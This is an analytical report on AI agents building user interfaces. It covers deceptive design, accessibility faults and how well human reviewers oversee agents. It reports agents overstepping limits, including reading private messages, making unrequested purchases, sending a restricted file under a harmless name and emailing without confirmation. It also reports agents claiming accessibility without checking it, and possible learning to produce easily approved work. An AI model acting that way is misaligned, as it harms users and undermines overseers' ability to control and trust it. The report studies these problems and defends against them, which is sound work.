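The human values did best, and Chen and colleagues think this is because the models could turn them into specific design choices. For example, the rule about informed consent led a model to put "View Details" on a product card instead of "Buy Now", and the rule about feeling calm led to neutral colours and less cluttered layouts. An instruction to avoid deception only helps if the model recognises a design as deceptive, and models seem to treat many of these designs as normal.

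The values prompt may have done well partly for less interesting reasons. It was much longer than the single sentence about deception and covered more ground, and it happened to match some of the scoring. One rule required models to disclose what personal information they collect, and a missing privacy notice was among the things annotators most often marked as deceptive. Calm colours would also avoid the marks given to urgent ones.

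The result is also uncertain, because differences this large between the five instructions would arise about one time in five even if the instructions had no effect. The whole improvement came from Gemini, whose count fell by half, while DeepSeek's did not change. The six components did not include a cancellation form, so we don't know whether the values prompt would have produced a fair one.

Adding such rules to an agent's instructions is still worth trying because it takes almost no effort. Developers already write ethical expectations into the files that guide their coding agents, according to *Ethics by Configuration* (2026), which calls for benchmarks to test whether this changes what the agents do. But even with the best prompt, nearly four in ten components had a deceptive element. Asking a model to remove these elements afterwards may not be enough either. In a 2025 experiment by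 Schäfer and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues cite, GPT-4o removed the code behind possible tricks in 45% of cases and sometimes added new ones.

### Newer models and human designers

Both studies used models that are now well over a year old, and nobody seems to have published a comparable audit of 2026 models. It is unclear from the older results how newer models would behave. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the most deceptive components in the main audit but also responded best to the values prompt. If newer models follow instructions more closely, they could become more deceptive when a business asks for sales and less deceptive when it asks for fairness.

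Lin has planned an audit that would help. It covers the coding agent Cursor, the interface generator v0 and the website builder Framer AI. Lin plans to collect 50 designs from each tool for each of four kinds of prompt, 600 in all. One kind is an explicit request for a cancellation process that is as difficult as possible, which would show whether the tools refuse. Lin's paper, published in June 2026, reports no results yet.

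It's also unclear whether models are worse than people. Krauß and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Mathur and colleagues, which estimated that at least 11.1% of about 11,000 shopping websites contained deceptive designs. That is far lower than 55.8%, even though it counts whole websites rather than single components. But the study used an automated search that relied mainly on text, so it would have missed most bright buttons and absent privacy notices. It also didn't have designers' explanations to draw on.

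Chen and colleagues compare only the share of each type of deceptive element. Social engineering, such as messages about low stock, made up 91% of the deceptive elements on the human-made sites but 14% of those from the models. Interface interference made up 5.6% on the human-made sites and 63.2% from the models. Some of this gap probably comes from how each study searched for deceptive elements. A fair test would have the same annotators examine cancellation pages made by people and by models, without knowing which were which.

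Even if the rates turned out to be equal, delegation would change who knows about the decision. A designer who hides a cancel button usually knows why, and a colleague can ask about it. An agent can produce the same page for a manager who doesn't realise there was a decision to make.

### What the law forbids

Krauß and colleagues note that several of the models' designs, particularly those with fake reviews, would break current EU law. The Digital Services Act also bans deceptive interfaces, but the blog post *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that this ban applies only to online platforms and excludes practices covered by older consumer and privacy laws. A gym's own website therefore falls under the older, more general laws.

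On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would extend the ban to every business with an online interface. It would forbid designs "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" and blacklist specific practices, and the Commission could later add to the list. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) mentions false claims that a product has almost sold out, a trick that also appeared in the shoe shop pages. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for widespread infringements. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree to the proposal. Its current wording concerns a design's likely effect, so a gym could not excuse its page by saying that nobody had asked for the trick.

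In the US, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices in general. Deceptive Design's *Reading list* includes the agency's 2023 case accusing Amazon of enrolling people in Prime without their consent and sabotaging their attempts to cancel, and a similar case against Adobe in 2024. California goes further on privacy and prohibits companies from using dark patterns to obtain consent. State and city rules, like New York's on cancellation, add other duties.

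### The people who did not object

In the shoe shop experiment, each participant saw the page and had two chances to ask for changes, yet all 20 ended up with a deceptive page and most were pleased with it. When they explained how satisfied they were, they talked about whether the page looked good and worked properly, and hardly mentioned whether it was fair to customers until the researchers asked.

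Lack of knowledge could explain much of this, since 15 of the 20 participants rated their knowledge of deceptive design as novice or advanced beginner. But the four who objected included one novice and none of the three who called themselves proficient. One of those three gave a neutral rating because he could have intervened but had not. Three people are too few to settle the question, but Chen and colleagues also cite research in which people who knew about deceptive designs still failed to recognise them in practice.

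The argument that a human reviewer will catch an agent's mistakes is therefore weak here. Reviewers may have little time, but even with enough time they have to know what to look for and actually look for it. Missing elements are the hardest to spot, such as a close button, a privacy notice or a feature the law requires for disabled users. A reviewer also needs a reason to object, and the gym manager might notice the pre-ticked pause and like it.

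Specific questions would probably help more than a general request to check the page. Chen and colleagues asked the models what makes each component appear and what users can do with it. The answers revealed sign-up forms that would pop up after a set time and couldn't be dismissed, which the annotators could not have told from a picture. A manager could ask her agent the same two questions about the cancellation page. Chen and colleagues also want AI companies to show a warning and a short checklist when someone generates a risky component, such as a sign-up or cancellation form. People could then look where the deception is instead of inspecting every search panel.

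Software can do part of this work. Lin proposes a program that compares the sizes of the "accept" and "decline" buttons, measures their contrast and looks for phrases such as "offer expires". People would then review whatever it flags. The program would easily find the gym's bright "keep" button, but it could overlook a page that has no cancel button to measure.

None of these studies tested whether warnings or checklists make people more likely to object. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) lists as an open question for researchers whether developers who rely on coding agents for a long time become less likely to notice ethical problems. Researchers could mix ordinary pages with a cancellation form that only lets members pause, and see who stops the form, with and without a checklist, and with and without a bonus for keeping members.

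Making people responsible may not be enough to change this. Seventeen of the 20 participants said that whoever wrote the prompts should answer for the consequences of the page, but they said so only when the researchers asked, after the pages were finished.

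## Accessibility failures in ninety generated websites

A gym can publish a cancellation page that a blind member can't use, even if it doesn't want to trap its members. Web accessibility means that people with disabilities can perceive, understand and operate a website, often through a screen reader, voice control or a keyboard instead of a mouse. The main international standard, the World Wide Web Consortium's Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), consists of success criteria, which are specific requirements that a page meets or fails. One requires ordinary text to have a contrast of at least 4.5 to 1 with its background. A common mid-grey on white reaches only about 2.8 to 1. Another criterion requires every button to have a name that a screen reader can read aloud.

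Agents ought to do well on accessibility because the requirements are public and precise, so an agent doesn't have to guess at anybody's taste. A button with no accessible name also makes the gym no money, unlike the deceptive defaults that models copy from real shops.

### Ninety websites, none of them fully accessible

In *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026) had agents build 30 websites each for a course catalogue, a meal planner and a travel journal with charts. The prompts described features but not how to build them. The agents were Codex, Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode, using GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro or Qwen 3.8 Max at several levels of reasoning effort.

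Many faults appear only after somebody opens a menu or fills in a form. A script therefore went through each website as a user would, for instance by creating a recipe and adding it to the weekly plan, and saved snapshots along the way. Three automated checkers (axe-core, IBM's Equal Access checker and QualWeb) inspected the snapshots, and Huq and colleagues merged the results into a score:

score = 100 × (1 − (share of elements with a fault + share of checkable criteria violated) / 2)

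The score measures how widespread faults are, but it is a poor measure of how much they matter. Suppose the checkers cover 40 criteria and the gym's page has 100 elements. If the only fault is that 20 elements have text that is too pale, the score is 88.75. If the only fault is that the final cancel button doesn't respond to the keyboard, the score is 98.25, even though some members can't cancel at all.

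None of the 90 websites was fully accessible. They scored 88.33 on average and had 80.43 faulty elements each, with a range from 2 to 425. Yet 80 of them passed every functional test. Some of the faults were very common:

| Requirement | Websites that failed it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Enough contrast | 90 | Pale labels and table headings |
| Names and roles that software can read | 58 | Form fields and buttons without a name |
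| A hidden name that matches the visible words | 36 | A button showing "EpochHistory, in context" had the hidden name "Go to course catalog" |
| Everything works from the keyboard | 22 | Areas that only a mouse user could scroll |
| Text alternatives for images and charts | 21 | Charts without a name |

A sighted person using these websites with a mouse would probably notice only the pale text, and might miss even that. Contrast faults were numerous partly because sites tend to reuse their colours, so one bad choice can affect every label and button. For the same reason, changing one colour should fix many of these faults.

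### Thinking about accessibility without checking it

Huq and colleagues could read summaries of the agents' reasoning for 81 of the 90 runs. In 39 of these, the agent mentioned accessibility. But no agent in any of the 90 runs took any step to check it, such as running a free checker or calculating a contrast ratio.

On average, the agents took about 79 actions per website, 38 of them to verify their work. Their reasoning about accessibility mainly covered names, page structure, text alternatives and keyboard access. Contrast, which all the websites failed, was not a main topic. Websites whose agents had mentioned accessibility scored 89.73, compared with an average of 88.61, but the link between mentions and scores could be due to chance.

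So an agent can mention a requirement without checking whether its own page meets it. This failure differs from the missing hint in Anthropic's game maker, where nobody had thought of the requirement. It should be easier to fix, because someone only has to make the agent run the check.

Higher reasoning effort did not significantly improve accessibility scores, which averaged 88.06 at low effort, 88.44 at medium and 89.47 at high. Scores typically varied more than that across three runs with identical settings, with an average gap of 6.6 points between the best and worst runs. The choice of agent made no significant difference either.

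The choice of model affected the scores. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 92.85 and GPT-5.6 Sol 84.77, with the two open-weight models in between. Each average covers only nine websites, and the study left out stronger models such as Claude Fable 5.2, so the ranking may not last.

### Giving the agents a skill

Huq and colleagues then tested whether skills, instruction files that sometimes include scripts, would help. They found 3,658 distinct skills on GitHub that are mainly about web accessibility. Nearly all of the 50 most popular run only when a person asks for them, so they are little use to a gym manager who has never heard of the WCAG accessibility guidelines. The researchers rewrote two of them so that agents would use them unprompted after building a website. One was a general accessibility audit, and the other included three scripts for measuring contrast.

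Agents rebuilt 24 of the websites with each skill, using the same settings as before:

| | No skill | General skill | Contrast skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accessibility score | 88.06 | 92.13 | 92.56 |
| Elements with too little contrast | 12.53% | 4.60% | 3.98% |
| Runs with any accessibility check | 0 of 24 | 11 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| Functional tests passed | 97.44% | 78.43% | 94.27% |
| Tokens used per run | 2.84 million | 4.36 million | 4.01 million |

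Both skills helped, but no website became fully accessible, and five of the 24 scored lower with the general skill than without it.

The general skill prompted agents to think about accessibility much more than to check it. Agents mentioned accessibility in all 22 runs with readable reasoning, ten times on average, but ran no check in 13 of the 24 runs. The contrast skill was better at prompting checks, and 157 of the 166 checks made with it used its supplied scripts. Agents seem more likely to measure something when they have a program for it than when they have a page of advice, though this is tentative because only two skills were compared.

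The general skill also broke website functions, which harms blind users too. Functional correctness fell by 19.01 points overall and by 30.56 points in the meal planner, where the websites passed only 62.5% of their tests. Huq and colleagues don't establish why. Agents applied the skill after building the websites, so perhaps they rewrote working forms and menus without testing them again.

Some repairs also created new barriers. Agents gave buttons longer hidden names for screen readers, but these names no longer contained the words shown on the button. People using voice control say the words they can see, so the software may fail to find the button.

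More precise feedback may do less harm. For *WebAccessVL*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 500 manually corrected web pages and gave it a checker's list of the faults on each new page. Faults fell from 5.34 to 0.211 per page, and about 90% of the pages kept their layout. GPT-5, given general instructions about WCAG, reduced faults to 1.68 per page but preserved the layout on only 0.5% of pages, by a rather strict measure. The same checker listed the faults and counted those that remained, so these results can't show what happened to faults it doesn't detect.

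### Whether people do better

Most of the web fails these requirements too. WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* (2026) reports that the home pages of the top million websites had an average of 56.1 detected errors, up from 51 a year earlier. Ott (2026), in *This, Still Not for Everyone*, adds that 95.9% of the pages had at least one detected failure, only slightly down from 97.8% in 2019. Low-contrast text is the most common failure here as well, and WebAIM (2025) found it on 79.1% of home pages.

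Comparing 80.43 with 56.1 doesn't show that agents are worse than people. WebAIM runs one checker on home pages, while Huq and colleagues ran three on whole journeys, which gave them many more chances to find faults. Dividing by page size doesn't fix this because, as WebAIM warns, adding invisible containers can lower a page's error rate. Some of WebAIM's million pages also presumably came from AI tools.

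An earlier study, *Human or LLM?* (Suh and Malek, 2025), compared human and model code more directly and found slightly lower fault rates in the models' code. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder rewrote the interface code of ten real websites from summaries of the original. IBM's checker found faults in 42.5% of the elements at risk on the human versions, against 34.7% and 34.8% for the two models. QualWeb found faults in 12.5%, against 10.5% and 11.3%. The models were better at contrast and image descriptions but worse at ARIA, the code that assistive software uses to identify a complex element and what it does. Their task was also easier than starting from a short prompt, because people had already designed the pages.

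Asking for accessible code in the prompt did not reliably help. By IBM's measure, GPT-4o's fault rate rose from 34.7% to 38.6%. Giving the model the results of an accessibility review lowered the rate to 29.2%, though QualWeb showed no such improvement.

These comparisons give a company little reason to hand the work back to ordinary developers for the sake of accessibility. Developers have had the same rules for years and mostly haven't followed them. An agent that runs an accessibility checker every time could easily do better than the average human team.

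### What the law requires

Huq and colleagues' claim that US and EU law now require any published website to be accessible is too broad. In the US, the Americans with Disabilities Act treats public bodies and private businesses separately. State and local governments must meet WCAG 2.1 at level AA, the middle of three levels. The Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) extended the deadline to 26 April 2027 for governments serving 50,000 or more people, and to 26 April 2028 for smaller ones. A congressman had written to the department that generative AI can't reliably repair science and mathematics materials at scale without human oversight.

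Private businesses open to the public may not discriminate against disabled customers, but no federal regulation sets a technical standard for their websites. Palamountain (2026), on a blog about the Act, describes work on such a rule as "paused indefinitely". The New York gym could therefore face a lawsuit over its cancellation page, but it has no federal checklist to test the page against beforehand.

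EU law covers more of the private sector. The European Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025, but only to the products and services it lists, as e-include's *The European Accessibility Act* explains. These include online shops, consumer banking and e-books, according to Taylor Wessing's *Impact of the European Accessibility Act on e-commerce*. *EAA*, a guide for online sellers, notes an exemption for businesses with fewer than ten employees and under €2 million in revenue. A larger European gym that sells memberships online would probably have to comply, but a personal travel journal would not.

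### What a checker can't find

A website can pass an automated check and still be inaccessible. *InterA11y* (Zhong, Mallavarapu et al., 2026) cites research showing that WAVE, the checker WebAIM uses, covers only 13 of WCAG's 86 criteria. HTTP Archive cites a comparison in which every popular tool found fewer than half of the errors. A simple rule can detect that an image has no description, but it can't determine whether a description is useful or whether keyboard focus moves to a sensible place when a window closes.

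Language models can find more faults, though this depends largely on the kind of fault. *Large Language Models for Web Accessibility* (2026) reports that GenA11y, a checker built on GPT-4o, found 87.61% of the issues in its own evaluation, while the next best tool found 38.20%. Zhong and colleagues tested GenA11y with newer models on ten criteria that often require someone to operate the page, and it found only 31% of the issues.

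The paper's own system, InterA11y, gives a model a rubric and tools that press keys, track focus and record what a screen reader would announce. In a test on 197 elements from real web pages, which experts had labelled, the system found 79.0% of the faults, and about 93% of the faults it reported were real. It caught almost every missing description and unclear link, but only about half of the faults involving the keyboard, focus or feedback to the user.

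Two general-purpose web agents with the same rubrics but only ordinary browser tools found 22.2% and 36.0% of the faults. With InterA11y's tools they found 44.9% and 42.3%, so knowing the criteria was again not enough without a way to test them.

Huq and colleagues also asked three blind people to try websites from the study, and the problems they reported did not follow the checkers' counts. The testers reported ten, seven and five problems on a meal planner where the checkers had found 15 faulty elements. On a travel journal with 25 faulty elements, they reported two, two and three. Part of the reason may be that pale text doesn't affect people who listen to the page. A team that went by the checkers' totals would have fixed the travel journal first, even though these testers had more trouble with the meal planner.

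The general skill reduced the testers' reports from 38 to 32 across three pairs of websites, a much smaller improvement than in the contrast figures. The test was small, and the testers came from a mailing list for blind and visually impaired programmers, so they were probably more skilled than most users. People with low vision or limited use of their hands would have run into other problems.

### Where to put the people

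A program can check for pale text and unnamed buttons after every change and stop the agent from finishing until the page passes, as OpenAI's linters do for code. No person should have to look for these faults. The functional tests should then run again, given what the general skill did to the meal planner. Somebody still has to make accessibility a condition of finishing, and the gym manager is unlikely to think of it. The makers of the agents and website builders are better placed to turn these checks on for everyone.

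A sighted manager's final approval would catch few of these faults, because most of them aren't visible. It would be much more useful at that stage to have disabled people try the most important tasks, such as joining, paying and cancelling. Huq and colleagues paid each tester $60 for an hour and a half, or $180 for tests of six websites, not counting the researchers' time.

A small gym won't recruit disabled testers every time an agent changes a page. A platform such as Lovable could ask disabled people to test its standard forms, menus and buttons, and to repeat the tests when those parts change. The gym would still need to check how the parts work together on its own page, but people would already have tried them with a screen reader.

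## Whether human reviewers can keep up with agents

Most people who oversee agents have to approve one thing after another while trying to get their own work done, so they can't give each approval the full attention that a blind tester can give a few websites in an hour and a half. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents, as companies now build them, weaken the people who should be checking them. It is a position paper based on other people's research and contains no new experiment.

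### How overseeing an agent could weaken the overseer

The argument starts with the claim that an agent produces plans, reasoning, tool calls and finished work faster than a person can read them. The overseer is usually also the user, who wants the task done and has to judge at the same time whether each step is safe. The evidence for this part of the argument comes from how agents work and from studies of their users, mostly programmers. It is hard to dispute, and OpenAI's team stopped reading every change before merging it for much the same reason.

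The second step is passive approval. People who repeatedly answer the same kind of prompt stop paying attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, adds to the problem. Research on automation bias draws on fields such as medicine and aviation, while the evidence on approval fatigue comes largely from coding agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the users had let the agent approve its own actions, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases the prompt did not make clear what the command would do. These reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often approval prompts work.

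Usage data can also mislead. Experienced users of Claude Code let more individual steps through unchecked. They may have learned when to trust it, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what agents may do, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver.

The third step is that someone who only approves an agent's work loses track of what it has done and why, and is then badly placed to step in. Research on automation has described this "out-of-the-loop" problem since the 1990s. Newer evidence includes Dhanorkar and Passi's interviews with 17 experienced developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Mitchell and colleagues conclude from these interviews that developers become "cognitively distant from the code they must review" and tend to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. The interviews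 also offer some grounds for optimism, since the developers set limits before the agent started and planned the work with it.

In the last step, people's skills fade. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for the rare moments when the operator has to step in. Mitchell and colleagues support this with an observational study of doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies, a review of research on students, and an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker brain connectivity. The colonoscopy study can't establish that AI caused a decline because it was observational, and weaker connectivity during a task doesn't show a lasting loss of skill.

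None of the evidence for these four steps comes from product design. The problems of volume and approval fatigue probably apply there too, because a designer with forty screens to approve is in much the same position as a programmer with forty changes. It's less clear that the loss of skill does. A doctor who lets software spot growths gets less practice at spotting them, which is the skill she needs to check the software. A designer who stops drawing but reviews fifty screens a day still practises judging screens, and might get better at it if she finds out how users fared with them.

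Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. AI companies use people's approval to train and evaluate their systems, so approvals from tired people could teach agents to produce work that is easy to approve. In design, agents would presumably learn to produce screens that nobody objects to.

### Planted errors, breaks and separate roles

The paper proposes six groups of remedies. On the gym's cancellation page, they might look like this:

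| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The manager writes down how cancelling should work before she sees the agent's version |
| Decision design | The agent shows related changes together and asks before it publishes anything |
| Behavioural monitoring | A colleague occasionally plants a broken cancel button to see whether she notices |
| Training and exercises | She lays out a page without AI every few weeks |
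| Workload and scheduling | She takes breaks from reviewing, or shares the job |
| Role design | Whoever approves the page earns no bonus for keeping members |

Some of these measures have been used or tested in other settings. Airports insert images of weapons among real X-rays of luggage to measure how well screeners are doing. A 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues found that making people think before they accept AI advice can reduce over-reliance, although users seem to like such systems less. The last row is most relevant to the pre-ticked pause. The argument for separating the roles is based on reasoning about incentives. Mitchell and colleagues do not report a trial of that separation with AI agents, or a trial of the full set of measures.

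They admit that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. Such reuse could easily make reviews worse, since a designer who knows her boss counts her rejections may start rejecting good work.

### What people do when they can refuse

People say they want to approve important actions. In *Assistant or Actor?*, 20 computer science students used an agent, OpenClaw, for five everyday tasks. One was to write to a professor, and the agent sent the email without showing a draft. All 20 called the missing confirmation the riskiest part of the task, including one who had told the agent to send the email. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated how much they wanted to approve the action first at 4.65 on average, compared with 2.40 to 2.85 for the other tasks. Most thought the email itself was adequate or good. The study calls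 it "delegation regret" when people regret letting an agent act even though it did the job competently.

Stakes alone did not explain the result. The students were most relaxed about the highest-stakes task, checking which file to submit for a grade, because the agent only gave advice and they submitted the file themselves. The email differed from the other tasks in several ways, so the study can't separate the effect of irreversibility from the effect of someone else seeing the email. The study also measured what the students wanted, not whether they would have spotted a mistake in a preview.

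People often approve an agent's overreach even when they can refuse it. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned tasks, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action let 40.3% of the overreach through. Carelessness doesn't explain all of these approvals, since most of this group approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, and the simulation cost them no money. Participants reported high control in every version of the experiment, including the one that protected them least, so a feeling of control is poor evidence that a review is working.

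Better approval screens can help a good deal. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which would break a restriction that the user had set earlier. In one case, the user allows the agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file with a harmless name, which it has built from the raw invoices. The volunteers saw one of four screens:

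| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a summary of what the action would do | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

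Most of the improvement came from showing more facts, and the further gain from the summary could be due to chance. The better screens took about twice as long as the simplest one and felt much more demanding. Half the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to be suspicious. A reviewer who sees one bad decision in fifty would probably be less alert.

More information can also make people overconfident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues asked 12 employees of a technology company to judge whether an agent's finished answers were correct. A new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with a green tick beside each requirement the agent had assessed as met. Accuracy rose only from 73% with the old display to 77% with the new one. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of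 the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the improvement came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. When people missed an error, their average confidence was 4.82 out of 7 with the new display and 3.64 with the old one.

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which requests or answers were wrong, but people reviewing a design often have no such standard. The people who accepted deceptive shoe-shop pages and the students who overlooked how alike their websites were each judged only one product, so approval fatigue is unlikely to explain what they missed.

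### When a review is worth its cost

A review pays for itself when:

(chance of a bad decision) × (chance the reviewer catches it) × (loss avoided) > cost of reviewing

Suppose 2% of an agent's decisions about a gym's website are bad. A reviewer checks each decision and catches half of the bad ones, saving $10,000 each time. The average review is worth 0.02 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $100, so if it takes half an hour and costs $40, the gym should pay for it. If fatigue cuts her catch rate to 10%, the same review is worth $20, which is less than it costs, even though the agent still makes bad decisions at the same rate.

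A catch rate of 50% is fairly realistic for rested people who know they are looking for errors, since Grunde-McLaughlin's participants caught 54% in about four minutes per answer. The formula can also be used to estimate the value of a good approval screen. Hossain's volunteers caught 45% of the unsafe requests with the simplest screen and 76% with the best one. With the gym's figures, that improvement would raise the value of a review from $90 to about $152 for 17 more seconds of work. The gym would have to subtract the cost of wrongly rejected good decisions, which were slightly more common with the best screen.

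Reviewing an AI's work can take as long as doing the work. *Should You Actually Add AI To That?* (Yocco, 2026) gives the example of a health insurer whose AI wrote complete decisions on benefits appeals. Reading one carefully enough to sign it took about as long as writing one, so specialists who used the tool were slower than those who ignored it. The team then had the AI find the relevant policies and earlier decisions, and left the writing to the specialists.

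The loss that a review can prevent depends partly on whether the gym can undo the decision. If the agent picks an ugly blue for a button, somebody will notice and change it, and an earlier review might have saved $50. At the same 2% and 50% rates, that review is worth 50 cents. If the agent emails the wrong price to every member, the gym can't recall the email, and the damage begins at once. The manager should therefore review the email but not the button color.

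Even when a choice is easy to undo, the loss grows until somebody notices. Suppose the pre-ticked pause costs members a total of $200 a day. The loss is $400 if someone complains after two days, but $10,000 if nobody does for fifty days. The manager may also count the $200 a day as income and so conclude that the review isn't worth doing. New York's refunds and fines shift some of the loss back to the gym, which gives her a reason to do the review.

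Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that better-aligned agents will make human oversight unnecessary. They reply that no such agents exist yet and that some failures are unavoidable when users want conflicting things. Both points seem right, but under the formula, many reviews could stop being worth their cost even before agents became perfect. If only 0.2% of decisions were bad, the $100 review would be worth $10. Its value might fall further, because people are worse at noticing things they rarely see.

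### Why providers sell autonomy and oversight tools together

A reviewer can only use the previews, logs and permission settings that a provider chooses to build. *Delegation and Oversight* (Caro-Burnett, 2026) models that choice. In the model, a provider offers a range of products, each with a price, a limit on how much the AI may do alone, and a basic or rich interface. A rich interface includes tools for instructing the AI and for overseeing it, such as activity logs and approval controls.

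Users differ in "readiness", which is how much they gain from delegating, and the provider can't observe it. The AI's reliability on a particular task is also hidden, from both the provider and the user. After choosing a product, the user hears only whether the AI is willing to continue, and then decides how much of the work to hand over, up to the product's limit. Her expected payoff is:

(1 − share delegated) + share delegated × (readiness − expected loss from errors)

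Doing everything herself is worth 1 to the user. Suppose her readiness is 1.5 and the expected loss from errors is 0.8. Delegating everything is then worth 0.7, so she should keep the work. But in the model, the AI accepts any task worth more than zero, regardless of what the user could have achieved alone, so it offers to continue. She has to decide whether to let it without knowing how reliable it is.

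A richer interface reduces the loss from errors. Caro-Burnett's main result is that the most profitable product range gives users with higher readiness more autonomy and a richer interface, or at least no less of either. People who delegate more lose more when the AI makes mistakes, so they will pay more for tools that prevent mistakes. Caro-Burnett assumes that high readiness is at least as common as low readiness and imposes a technical condition on how reliability varies. If the AI is accurate enough, the pattern holds under much weaker assumptions.

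Real products roughly fit this pattern. Caro-Burnett scored 35 products with ChatGPT's help and found a correlation of 0.55 between autonomy and interface richness, rising to 0.90 among 14 general-purpose commercial products. The products were hand-picked, so they illustrate the pattern more than they test it.

In the model, providers also have a reason to limit autonomy that is unrelated to safety. If the cheap plan did too much, customers who would have paid for the expensive plan would buy the cheap one instead. A limit on what an agent may do is therefore weak evidence that its provider thinks more autonomy would be dangerous.

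The model leaves out most of what worries Mitchell and colleagues. It assumes that oversight tools take no attention to use, although the better screens in Hossain's trial took twice as long to read. It also assumes that readiness doesn't decline as people use the product, so it doesn't account for loss of skill. High readiness doesn't mean that someone can check the agent's work. A gym manager who can't build a page herself may gain more from delegating than a designer would, but she may be unable to understand an activity log. The model also omits the members who use her page.

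### Fewer, larger decisions

The obvious way to handle the volume is to ask people about fewer things. Osmani and Horthy follow the same idea by moving review earlier in the process.

Reviewing only an agent's most important decisions can prevent greater losses than reviewing all of them. Suppose an agent makes 100 decisions about a gym's website, 2% of which are bad. A mistake costs $10,000 on ten of the decisions and $100 on the other ninety. A manager who reviews everything gets tired and catches 10% of the mistakes, so her reviews save an expected 10 × $20 + 90 × $0.20 = $218. If she reviews only the ten important decisions and catches half of the mistakes, she saves an expected $1,000. Even if the agent misjudged seven of the ten as minor and didn't show them to her, reviewing the other three would save an expected $300. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) reports a similar result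 from a simulation, in which sending a reviewer everything is less safe than sending a selection. But both the simulation and this example assume that reviewers tire as their workload grows, so neither can show that real people become more careful when they have less to review.

Yan's experiment tests this more directly. In a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions by itself, so people saw only ten of the 18 prompts, including all seven for overreaching actions. They approved 46.1% of the overreaching actions, slightly more than people who had to answer every prompt. The session took only about 11 minutes, though, which is probably too short for serious fatigue, so having fewer prompts might still make people more careful over a working day.

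A third group set one rule in advance for each of four categories, such as spending money or reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions later. Prompts fell to an average of 10.9, but this group blocked only about 40% of the overreach, compared with 60% among people who approved each action. A person had explicitly approved nine-tenths of the overreach that got through. The participants may have chosen "ask" because they didn't know what the agent would try to do, and a manager who has never seen the cancellation page is in a similar position.

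Reviewing an agent's work only after it has finished can waste time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) had 48 people monitor agents and repair their mistakes. Checks at chosen points during the task cut the total time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of the participants preferred them. Later steps can depend on an early mistake, so if it is found only at the end, the whole task may need redoing. More reliable agents would presumably need fewer checks.

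The reply therefore seems right about small, reversible choices, which people can safely stop approving one by one. It is weaker on large choices, because asking people to review fewer things does not guarantee that they will review them properly. Lopopolo skips plans he knows he won't read. Tomašev and colleagues consider it crucial to establish how many agents one expert can oversee without too much fatigue or error, and they expect the answer to depend on the task.

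For the gym, it might be enough for the agent to stop twice for the manager. Before the agent builds the page, she could decide whether members should see an offer and what happens if they change nothing. Before the page goes live, she could try to cancel a test membership herself, which takes a few minutes and doesn't require reading anything the agent has written.
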